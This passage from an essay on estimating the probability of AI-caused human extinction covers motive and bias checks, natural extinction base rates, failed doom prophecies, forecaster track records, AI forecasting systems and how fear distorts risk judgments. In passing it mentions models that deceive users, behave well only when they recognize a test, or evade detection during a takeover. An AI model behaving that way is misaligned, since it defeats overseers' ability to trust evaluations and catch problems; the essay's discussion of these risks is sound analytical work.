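A selected group can also influence people outside it. One commenter on the tournament noticed that its background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, that four of them were 5%, and that most came from people connected with effective altruism. The commenter suspected that the experts had stayed close to those numbers. A participant whose estimate was 22% suspected that some people had kept their estimates low because they feared looking crazy if they went above the most pessimistic figures in the material.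 Neither guess has been tested, and both could be right about different people.

### Why a motive doesn't refute an argument

Dismissing a warning because it could help the speaker's career is an example of the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of its source. A company that denies the danger to protect its share price could also be right.

A motive matters when we rely on someone's word. Suppose a reader puts the risk at 2% and then hears an expert's warning. The reader thinks the expert would give this warning 80% of the time if the risk were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, so the likelihood ratio is 4 and the estimate rises to about 7.5%. The reader then learns that the expert has a book to sell, and raises the 20% figure to 60%. The ratio falls to 1.33 and the estimate to about 2.6%. If the expert were equally likely to give the warning whether or not the risk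 was real, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate would return to 2%.

The reader's estimate doesn't fall below the original 2%, because discovering a motive can only cancel the weight the reader gave to the warning. It is a mistake to lower the original estimate because a doomer turned out to be greedy, or to raise it only because an AI company's reassurances were self-serving.

Arguments are different from testimony because we can check them without trusting the speaker. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI into conclusions and premises, then compared optimists with pessimists on existential risk. About 40% of the underlying disagreements were about what causes what, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values.

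The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks humanity would get no second chance after a failure. We couldn't learn whether progress will be gradual by finding out who pays each of them. Koçak and colleagues analyzed only what the speakers said and make no claims about why they said it, so hidden motives may still have influenced which premises seemed convincing.

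### Looking for a motive in an estimate

People are usually better at spotting other people's motives than their own, so questions that don't depend on self-knowledge are helpful. Nobody has tested these questions on estimates of extinction risk, but the first resembles an instruction that reduced bias in Lord, Lepper and Preston's 1984 experiment.

1. **Would they accept evidence this good if it pointed the other way?** Someone who cites a test in which a model deceived its users should ask how they would treat an equally careful test in which it was honest. They may have a good reason to treat the two differently, since a model that recognizes a test might behave well only for that reason. But they should then be able to say what good result would count.
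2. **Has good news ever lowered the estimate?** They should name the news and the size of the change. A sceptic should do the same for bad news. If nothing comes to mind, they can write down two things that could happen in the next year and would move the estimate by a third in the unwelcome direction.
3. **What would it cost them to change their mind?** A safety researcher who halved their estimate might have to explain it to donors and friends. An engineer who raised theirs from 0.1% to 10% might feel obliged to quit. The answer doesn't change the estimate, but it shows which side's arguments they have a reason to avoid.
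4. **What is their middle estimate?** They should choose a number that they think is as likely to be too low as too high. If it is lower than the one they usually give, they have probably added a safety margin.
5. **Would they give the same number anonymously?** If the public and private numbers differ, the private one is the one to examine.

Suppose a safety researcher usually puts existential risk at 20%. Their middle estimate is 14%, and they realize they added the other six points because they didn't want to be the person who failed to warn people. They remember lowering the number once, after governments agreed to new safety rules, so they do seem to respond to good news. They should report 14% and argue separately that a 14% risk justifies strong precautions.

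An engineer at an AI company puts existential risk at 0.1% and would give the same number anonymously. But they can't name any bad news that has ever raised it, and they admit they stopped reading about deceptive models because it made work unpleasant. The engineer hasn't looked at some of the evidence most likely to raise the number and should read it before giving another estimate, though this doesn't show that 0.1% is too low.

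## Comparing the estimate with base rates and track records

Someone can rule out every bias they know of and still make an estimate that is far from the truth, so it helps to compare the estimate with records that don't depend on their judgment: how often species like ours have gone extinct, how past warnings turned out, and how accurate forecasters have been on questions that have since been settled. These records are strong evidence that the risk from natural causes is low, but much weaker evidence about the risk from new technology.

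### 200,000 years without extinction

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If nature had the same small chance of wiping us out every year, the probability of lasting t years would be:

P(surviving t years) = e^(−μt)

Here μ is the yearly risk and e is about 2.718. If μ were 1 in 67,000, the exponent would be about −3 and we would have had only a 5% chance of surviving this long. A higher risk would make that chance even smaller. A yearly risk of 1 in 67,000 comes to about 0.15% a century, which is a reasonable upper limit on the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes, natural diseases and any natural hazards nobody has thought of.

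Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the same formula but chose other cut-offs for how much luck to allow. The table adds the 5% cut-off to theirs:

| Time survived | Chance of surviving that long | Yearly risk | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (our species) | 10% | 1 in 87,000 | 0.11% |
| 200,000 years (our species) | 5% | 1 in 67,000 | 0.15% |
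| 200,000 years (our species) | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% |
| 2 million years (all human species) | 10% | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% |

The second column gives the chance that we would have survived if the risk was that high. It doesn't give the chance that the risk was that high, which also depends on what else we know about natural hazards.

Other species' records fit these limits. One of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence, or about 0.02% a century. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen every 17,000 years, which is more often than most of the limits allow for extinction. But these eruptions don't always cause extinction, since our ancestors survived the most severe one of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago.

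Comparing an estimate with the limits can show that it is unreasonably high. Suppose someone puts the chance that a natural pandemic causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.8%. That is about 1 in 9,000 a year, which is above even the loosest limit in the table. To defend it, they would have to argue that something modern, such as air travel, has made natural diseases much more dangerous than they were for our ancestors.

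But the formula works only for risks that have stayed the same or fallen. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If they had a 1% chance of causing extinction each year, we would still have had a 44% chance of surviving until now. Over a century, that risk would add up to 63%, so our survival since 1945 can't rule out a risk that high. AI agents that can hack a company on their own have an even shorter history, and developers keep replacing them with more capable ones. If someone's 5% estimate comes mostly from AI, our 200,000 years of survival neither support nor contradict it.

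Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. They note that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times their loosest limit on natural risk. Both probabilities are guesses, but they show how easily a human-made risk could exceed the natural ones.

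### Why survivors always find that they survived

Nobody can look back on their own extinction. If a thousand planets each had a species like ours and most of those species died out, every remaining species would find that it had survived so far, however dangerous its planet was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this kind of bias in the record an "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. It could make the calculation above worthless, because we might be one of the lucky species.

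Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the length of our record is still informative. Suppose species typically die out within 1,000 years but need a million years on average to develop science. Almost all of them will die out first, and the few that develop science will have done so exceptionally fast, so they will typically find that their species is only about 1,000 years old. Ours is 200,000 years old, which suggests that our extinction risk is lower than theirs. In a model where science can arise by chance at any time, correcting for survivorship bias raises the limit from 1 in 87,000 to at most 1 in 53,000.

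The reply fails if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop, because every species that could ask the question would then have a record as long as ours, even on a very dangerous planet. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a fixed schedule is implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Culture can therefore develop at very different speeds, though this is only indirect evidence about science.

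### Predictions of doom that failed

Skeptics of AI warnings often point out that people have predicted the end of the world for centuries. Thousands of followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. The radio preacher Harold Camping announced that Judgment Day would come on 21 May 2011. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines on that scale didn't happen.

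A track record of extinction predictions can contain only failures, because nobody would be left to record a success. Ehrlich's prediction is a fairer test because a famine would have left people to say he was right. But warnings about disasters that leave survivors have sometimes come true. Experts warned for years that a hurricane could flood New Orleans before Katrina flooded it in 2005, and epidemiologists warned of a global pandemic long before 2020.

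So the result depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that someone chooses as comparable. A simple formula for estimating the chance that the next warning comes true, called the rule of succession, shows how much:

(warnings that came true + 1) ÷ (all warnings + 2)

A problem with using track records is that the estimate depends on which past warnings we choose. If we compare a new warning about AI with 200 failed religious prophecies, Laplace's rule of succession gives it a 1 ÷ 202, or 0.5%, chance of being right. If we compare it with ten failed warnings from scientists about technology they were building themselves, the chance is 1 ÷ 12, or 8%. With these invented counts, the second estimate is 17 times the first, even though every warning in both sets failed.

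Some predicted disasters also don't happen because people act on the warning. After the warning about aerosols and the ozone layer, governments agreed from 1987 to phase the gases out, so it would be a mistake to count this as a false alarm. The "millennium bug" is harder to classify. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that might have misread the year 2000. Little went wrong, but that was also true in countries that had spent much less. Before crediting action with preventing a disaster, we should look at what happened where people did little or nothing.

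We also shouldn't count a 10% warning as a failed prophecy when nothing happens. Camping was wrong because he said that the end would come, whereas someone who gives a 10% chance expects nothing to happen nine times out of ten. Even if ten people each gave an accurate 10% warning about a different disaster, there would be a 35% chance that none occurred. After 30 such warnings the chance would be only 4%, so a long enough list of warnings with no disasters would show that people were exaggerating.

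Failed prophecies show that people can feel certain the end is near without good reason, which justifies a low starting estimate when all we know is that somebody is predicting doom. Once we have heard their reasons, we need to judge those reasons, and Miller's reading of the Bible is not evidence about whether a company can control its AI.

### No reference class and no tested model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think no reference class is good enough for estimating the probability of extinction caused by AI. They argue this in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, first published in 2024 and reissued with a new preface in October 2026. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for this risk.

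The forecaster can count past cases, as car insurers do. Choosing a different set of drivers might change an insurer's estimate by 20%, but the estimate would still be good enough for setting prices. Choosing which cases to count is harder in geopolitics. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difficulty is a matter of degree, but they think extinction from AI is far less like anything in the past. They argue that we can't learn from extinct animals, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

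For some risks, such as asteroid impacts, the forecaster can also use a tested model, but nobody has a comparable one for AI. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should happen. Physicists can estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider guesswork. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Carissa Véliz similarly writes in The Irish Times that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". She also thinks the superforecasters' lower numbers are probably closer to the truth, but if we are clueless, it is hard to know which numbers are closer.

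Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record on other subjects doesn't show that a forecaster's estimate of existential risk is reliable. We wouldn't believe an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens would land this year. They add that, in practice, scoring can't reveal whether someone overestimates rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell with confidence which forecaster was better.

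That figure is so high because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, few of which are about rare events. If both answered the same questions and every event had a true chance below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough. A simpler test is to collect 300 events that a forecaster puts at 1% each, of which about three should happen. If none does, the forecaster is probably guessing too high, because if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no events. Researchers can therefore detect the habit in principle, but they can't easily show that someone who is accurate about lightning or plane crashes is also accurate about AI.

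The essay on AI Snake Oil says restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. In the comments, a reader named Aryeh Englander asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident about this if nobody can estimate that risk reliably. They put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That principle is about who has to justify a policy, and it doesn't make extinction any less likely.

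The essay's criticism of p(doom) estimates is mostly right, but it supports a wider range rather than a lower estimate. A reader who lowers their p(doom) from 10% to 0.1% because of the essay still has a poorly supported number.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and their AI as Normal Technology preface calls it extremely valuable. They think forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores, are more useful because people can check them. Some have now been settled.

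### What forecasters expected of AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has checked 38 of the questions from its 2022 tournament. Four were about how well AI would do on difficult tests, and AI did better than most participants expected on all of them. The table shows the probability each group had given to the result that came about:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
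| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Faster general progress than expected probably explains most of these results, so it is safer to treat them as roughly one surprise, which favors the experts by between two and four to one on the speed of AI. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, but that figure would apply only if the results were independent.

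The experts who forecast climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually captured, and the superforecasters expected 32 times as much. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in AI too, but there it made them more accurate.

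Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple program that assumed nothing would change, or another that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, so an estimate close to the base rate was hard to beat. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than the program that extended the trend.

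The institute also found that the correlations between accuracy on these questions and estimates of existential risk were all close to zero. The results therefore give little reason to prefer either the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction from AI or the experts' higher one. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as humans across most tasks, exists by then. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

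The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts from a more recent 18-month period in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A reader who took the leaders' six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

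Todd also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many people accused him of believing company hype. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. This result is convenient for Todd because it supports his view that AI is moving fast, but the tournament's results point the same way, and he included forecasts he got wrong.

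### Fast progress and extinction are separate questions

Most people who follow AI underestimated how fast it would improve. If they tended to exaggerate everything about AI, we would expect them to have overestimated its progress, so their record is evidence against such a tendency. It also gives anyone whose low estimate of the risk depends on slow AI progress a reason to doubt that estimate.

A track record of forecasting AI test scores doesn't show that estimates of extinction are right, because those also depend on whether people can control powerful AI and what happens if they can't. Someone could be unbiased about test scores and still overestimate the chance of disasters, which are more vivid and frightening.

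In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Richard Hanania accepts that people who said AI would improve very fast were clearly right, but asks where the predicted economic growth and job losses are. Their absence so far shows that a forecast can be right about AI's abilities and wrong about their effects. It doesn't prove much about extinction, because an economy can take years to adapt to a new technology.

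In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiology would no longer be a profession within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes him calling the prediction "way early" and explaining why. AI did learn to read scans, and regulators have approved about a hundred systems that do it. But cheaper scans led hospitals to order more of them, and Hinton had based his idea of the job on one former student, who disliked people and did nothing but interpret scans. This is a good example of the availability heuristic affecting an expert's forecast. However, it is a single case that people are sharing because he was wrong, so we can't use it to judge how accurate his other predictions are.

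The forecasting errors on AI progress should still change some estimates of extinction. In the earlier example with the panel's medians, raising the chance of rapid progress from 30% to 80% nearly doubled the overall estimate of an AI catastrophe. The results in the table could justify a similar change even for someone who hasn't changed their mind about how dangerous AI would be with or without rapid progress.

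### Smaller events that could serve as early indicators

We can't wait for extinction to check a forecast, so some researchers look for earlier events that should change people's estimates. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and turned their answers into 75 questions. On average, these were nine times as informative about the risk of extinction from AI as popular questions from forecasting websites.

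"Informative" here means that forecasters expected the answer to change their estimate. They could be wrong about which events matter, but writing down in advance which events would change an estimate, and by how much, makes it harder to explain them away later.

Harford points out that we can also observe losses of money or lives that fall far short of extinction, and we may learn something about larger risks from them. The asteroid estimates work this way, but the method requires knowing how quickly events become rarer as they get bigger. Suppose AI caused one accident a year that killed at least ten people. If accidents ten times as deadly were always a tenth as common, one that killed at least 800 million people would happen about once in 80 million years. If they were always half as common, it would happen about once in 240 years.

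Nobody has enough data on AI accidents to know which is closer. The relationship also might not hold for the most severe events, because a small accident could come from a careless mistake and an AI takeover from a system that was deliberately avoiding detection. A year without serious accidents would then be weaker evidence that a takeover is unlikely.

### AI systems that forecast catastrophe

AI systems now forecast these risks. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* on 11 September 2026 with four models: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The institute says the models search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with a short explanation, and that the forecasts are updated every week. AIRO's headline figure is the median of the models' answers.

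These were the first forecasts, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), for an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population:

| Cause | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Anything | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

The figures for AI are higher than those of the institute's human experts, who gave 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The models also disagreed with each other, with Opus 5 giving 1.5% for 2050 and GPT-6 Astra giving 7.5%. When each model assumed that AI would improve faster over the next six months than the model had predicted, the forecast for 2030 was 1.42 times as high.

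In a column written later in September, Harford reported the 2050 figure for AI as less than 5%. The weekly updates may explain the difference. If so, anyone who relies on AIRO should ask what new information changed the models' estimate, just as they would ask a person whose estimate had changed.

The reason to take these forecasts seriously is that AI has become very good at ordinary forecasting. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the institute's ForecastBench test. According to Epoch AI, the test's questions come from prediction markets and from databases of things such as share prices and armed conflicts. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes another set of comparisons, in which professional forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems in May. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best systems have since equaled or beaten top humans on traditional questions.

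Extinction is not a traditional question, and Astral Codex Ten lists several kinds of forecast on which AI is weaker or untested:

- **Questions with a condition**, such as what would happen if governments restricted AI. About a year ago, the institute found that AI did significantly worse on these.
- **Questions about cause and effect.** Researchers are testing these in a computer strategy game, where they can change one thing and replay the rest.
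- **Questions about AI progress.** Last summer, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, in 2026. AI has since solved one.
- **Questions about the distant future.** The one encouraging study looked at 25-year forecasts by humans, not AI.

Good forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it slightly. Some experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten suspect that this works badly for AI, where a theory about what happens as models get bigger may predict better than history. Others think forecasters have had one long run of bad luck since 2022. If the first group is right, forecasts about AI catastrophes could have the same flaw. Telling a model to assume fast progress doesn't fix the flaw, because the model raises its answers to every question about AI without working out what would follow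 from fast progress.

AIRO also isn't independent of the human estimates it might be used to check. The models can access published estimates of p(doom), and their training data probably includes years of argument about the subject. If their forecasts agree with the experts', this may be partly because they draw on the experts' work.

Astral Codex Ten describes an ideal test in which researchers remove all knowledge of recent events from a model and then ask it to forecast them. They could check its forecasts of decades of wars, inventions and epidemics without waiting for the events to happen, but they would still have no case of human extinction to score it on.

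## Separating the probability from the fear and from the decision to act

An estimate of extinction risk, whether it comes from a person or an AI model, doesn't determine how afraid anyone should be or what they should do. For example, nervous flyers may feel terrified during takeoff, know that a crash is very unlikely, and still fasten their seat belts, which makes sense because it takes almost no effort. They go wrong only if they confuse the fear, the probability and the decision, such as by taking their pounding heart as a sign that the plane will crash.

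People can make the same mistake about extinction. Someone who is frightened gives a high number, the number seems to justify drastic precautions, and campaigning for those precautions keeps the danger on their mind and renews the fear. The alarm can then continue out of habit, without any new evidence. Reassurance can also become a habit if someone who feels calm gives a low number, sees no need to look into the subject, and never reads anything that might disturb them.

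### Judging a risk by how it feels

People use the affect heuristic when they judge how risky or useful something is by how they feel about it. *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2003) contrasts these fast, instinctive reactions with deliberate analysis. Someone who dislikes nuclear power may conclude both that it is dangerous and that it isn't much use. But risk and usefulness often go together, since people accept dangerous technologies mainly when they get something in return.

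*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) found that telling people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology also changed their view of the other. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 people, using nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Most of the pattern held. People who read that the benefits were high rated the risks lower, and people who read that the risks were high rated the benefits lower. But reading that the benefits were low didn't make the risks seem higher. The experiment also can't show that feelings caused the pattern, because people may have inferred one judgment from the other.

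If the result carries over to AI, someone who uses a chatbot every day may rate the risk of extinction lower because the chatbot is useful. Its ability to write emails is no evidence that a far more capable system would be safe. Someone who hates AI-generated art may rate the risk higher for an equally poor reason. Even a mood unrelated to the risk can affect the estimate. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) cites an experiment by Johnson and Tversky in which people who had read sad newspaper articles gave higher estimates for floods, diseases and other causes of death than people who had read happy ones.

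### Paying $7 to avoid a 1% chance

Fear is also not very sensitive to changes in probability. Loewenstein and colleagues describe several experiments in which people waited for a possible electric shock while researchers measured their heart rate and sweating. People reacted more when they expected a stronger shock, but the chance of getting one made no difference unless it was zero. This is probably because fear comes from picturing the outcome, and people picture the same shock whether its probability is 1% or 99%.

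Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a bad outcome, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. These were the median answers:

| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A short, painful shock | $7 | $10 |

If avoiding a 99% chance of a shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance should be worth about 10 cents. But each person saw only one of the probabilities, and it is harder to tell how small 1% is without seeing 99% for comparison.

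Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, found something similar when they asked Harvard law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. With a plain description, the median was $25 for a risk of one in a million and $100 for a risk ten times as high. When the description called the cancer "very gruesome and intensely painful", the median was $200 for the smaller risk and $100 for the larger, so the students would pay no more to remove the larger risk. But each figure comes from only 13 to 20 students.

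Other results are less favorable. In another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's studies, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite film star. The kiss was preferred by 70% when they had only a 1% chance of getting what they chose, and by 35% when they were certain to get it. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with 7,218 people and found 47% and 51% respectively, a small difference in the opposite direction. They didn't repeat the shock study.

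Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007), in *A shocking experiment*, gave 37 people real shocks to the foot and had them choose between, say, a weaker shock that was more likely and a stronger one that was less likely. The researchers then fitted a standard formula for how much weight people give to a probability p:

weight = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, people weigh probabilities accurately. Lower values mean they overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The median for shocks was 0.685, almost the same as the 0.69 and 0.70 that earlier studies found for imaginary losses of money. At that value, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 4% and a 99% chance about 94%, so people would be expected to pay roughly 23 times as much to avoid the 99% chance. Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants offered less than one and a half times as much. But the smallest chance Berns and colleagues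 tested was 1 in 6, and people may treat much smaller ones differently.

*The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) provides the best evidence that emotion draws attention away from probability. Students first said how much they would pay to avoid various side effects of a drug. A student might name 20 francs for fever and 25 for insomnia. That student would then choose between a drug with a 15% chance of fever and one with a 10% chance of insomnia, and separately between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25. The second option is better both times, with an average loss of 2.50 francs instead of 3. In the last of the three studies, 76% of the 96 students chose between drugs as if they were only avoiding the worse side effect, however unlikely it was. Only 21% chose between sums of money that way. Students had to click on each probability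 to see it, and did so 4.0 times per choice for drugs and 5.5 times for money.

Emotion probably does weaken people's response to probability, but by less than you would think from the $7 and $10 offers. The researchers told people the probabilities in all of these experiments, so those who offered $7 knew the chance was 1% but gave it too much weight. Someone's fear of extinction could likewise be out of proportion to an accurate estimate of its probability. If they feel equally frightened at 1% and at 10%, they can't use the fear to tell which estimate is right.

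### Neglect in both directions

In *Probability Neglect*, Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that when people feel strong emotions, they focus on the bad outcome and pay too little attention to how likely it is, a pattern he calls probability neglect. They still give probability some weight, and they give it more when they can see what they lose by ignoring it. For example, he cites a study in which frequent flyers were less willing than other people to pay or wait to reduce a small risk of an air disaster.

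People can also neglect probability by treating a real risk as zero. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein points out that reminding people of past disasters makes them more likely to protect themselves. But vivid reminders also make people stop thinking about probability, so a campaign that overcomes indifference can cause overreaction.

People can test whether their estimate of extinction risk affects their decisions by listing the AI precautions they would support if the risk were 10%, and then if it were one in a million. If the lists are the same, the estimate has no effect. This applies both to someone who would reject every precaution even at 10% and to someone who would want a worldwide ban even at one in a million.

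### Why AI frightens some people and extinction often doesn't

Some dangers frighten people more than others that are just as likely. Paul Slovic and his colleagues traced much of the difference to dread, which is higher for dangers that seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, and unfamiliarity, which is higher for dangers that are new, poorly understood, hard to observe or slow to cause harm. AI seems likely to score high on both. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate risks they are used to, and that AI causes concern because we neither understand it nor feel in control of it.

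Outrage at whoever causes a risk can also make people feel more threatened by it. In a 1998 study that Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe, people felt more threatened by nuclear waste than by radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into basements, even when the risks were identical. The difference was about as large as the effect of making the risk 4,000 times higher. If AI companies are gambling with people's lives, those people have a legitimate complaint, but their anger doesn't make a catastrophe more likely.

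Many people who hear that AI could kill everyone feel little fear. According to New Humanist, 39% of Americans said in a 2024 YouGov poll that they were concerned about AI ending the human race, but few people anywhere had protested about it, whereas many had protested about climate change and nuclear weapons.

One explanation is that the danger is hard to picture. In an experiment on flight insurance, people offered to pay more for cover against death from terrorism than for cover against death from any cause, which includes terrorism. A bomb on a plane is easier to picture than "any cause", and perhaps easier than a takeover by software. Wiggins thinks a long power cut or a serious data breach involving AI could radically change how people see the risk. Such an event might make extinction feel much closer even if it revealed little about how likely extinction is.

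Feelings also don't grow in proportion to the size of a disaster. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, argue that when people value things by feeling rather than calculation, the amount makes relatively little difference. Eight billion deaths may therefore feel hardly worse than eight million. New Humanist notes that it is hard to rally people against a machine that might cure a relative's cancer, so AI's possible benefits may also hold back protest.

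Fear can make people avoid the subject. In a 1966 study, visitors to a state fair watched films about smoking and lung cancer. Those who saw the most frightening film were less willing to have a chest X-ray, although they cut down on smoking more than the others. Fear is also hard to sustain, as Slovic pointed out to Zeckhauser and Sunstein. A researcher who has put the risk at 20% for ten years may feel calm about it, so calm is as poor a guide to the probability as fear is.

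### The smoke-detector principle

People can have a good reason to act without being afraid or thinking that disaster is likely. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) explains this with an animal that hears a noise and must decide whether to run from a possible lion. Running uses 100 calories, and staying when there is a lion costs the equivalent of 10,000:

| | Lion | No lion |
|---|---|---|
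| Run | 100 | 100 |
| Stay | 10,000 | 0 |

If C is the cost of the precaution, L is the loss it prevents and p is the probability of danger, running always costs C, while staying costs p × L on average. Running is therefore better when p × L is greater than C, or:

p > C ÷ L

Here the threshold for running is 100 ÷ 10,000, or 1%. If an animal runs from 100 noises that each have a 1% chance of being a lion, about 99 of them will be harmless. The 100 runs burn 10,000 calories in total, equal to the loss from one lion attack. If the chance is even slightly above 1%, the animal does better by running every time, despite the false alarms. For the same reason, we accept smoke detectors that go off when someone burns toast.

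Suppose stopping a training run costs an AI company $1 million, and missing a real problem would cost it $100 million. When a monitor flags suspicious behavior, the company should stop the run if the chance of a real problem is above 1%. If it stops 30 runs that each have a 1% chance of a real problem, there is a 74% chance that none of them has one, so 30 false alarms in a row wouldn't show that the monitor was badly set. Several hundred in a row would be a reason to suspect that the true risk is below 1%.

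### Why nobody needs to inflate the number

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of a real problem at 3% and wants the company to pay for the $1 million precaution. Their estimate is already three times the 1% threshold for that precaution. If they said 20% to get people's attention, the company might later use that figure to decide on a $10 million precaution against the same loss. The threshold for the second precaution is 10%, so the company would mistakenly pay for it when the researcher's real estimate was too low to justify it.

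The formula already accounts for how terrible the outcome is through L. People who also raise p because the outcome is terrible count its severity twice, as some of those who read about the poisonous apples seem to have done. Zeckhauser and Sunstein warn that analysts can do this too, by making a cautious assumption at every step of a calculation. If an analyst doubles the figure at each of four steps, the result is 16 times too high.

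Opponents of a precaution don't need to argue for a lower probability either. An engineer can accept the 3% and argue that the precaution would cost more or achieve less than the researcher thinks.

### What false alarms cost

The formula counts the precaution as the only loss from a false alarm, but frequent alarms do other harm. *The evolution of personality disorders* notes that an overactive alarm system wastes energy, interrupts everything else and eventually damages the body. Frequent alarms can also use up an organization's attention. If a safety team gets 100 alarms a week and can investigate only ten, picked at random, a real one has a 10% chance of being investigated. A more sensitive detector could then make the company less safe by adding false alarms.

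Trust matters too, because people who have heard many false alarms may ignore a real one, just as some people take the battery out of a smoke detector that keeps going off. If each false alarm also costs T in lost trust, the threshold becomes:

p > (C + T) ÷ (L + T)

With C at 1, L at 100 and T at 4, the threshold for acting rises from 1% to 4.8%. These numbers are invented, and the harm from lost trust is hard to measure. That harm also depends on the kind of alarm. A researcher who announces that everyone will die loses a lot of trust if nothing happens, while a company that quietly runs an extra test doesn't lose any outsiders' trust. Someone who gives a 3% chance and explains why precautions are still worthwhile should lose less trust when nothing happens, because they said that was the likely outcome.

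Silencing alarms can also be dangerous. Doctors can usually suppress a cough safely, but Nesse points out that suppressing it too much after surgery can lead to pneumonia. Likewise, a company that tells staff to stop raising concerns because the last 50 were unfounded may miss a real problem.

### Where the formula strains

Nesse's formula assumes that the precaution gives complete protection. Precautions against AI disasters rarely would, and some could cause harm themselves. A more realistic version is:

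p × e × L > C + R

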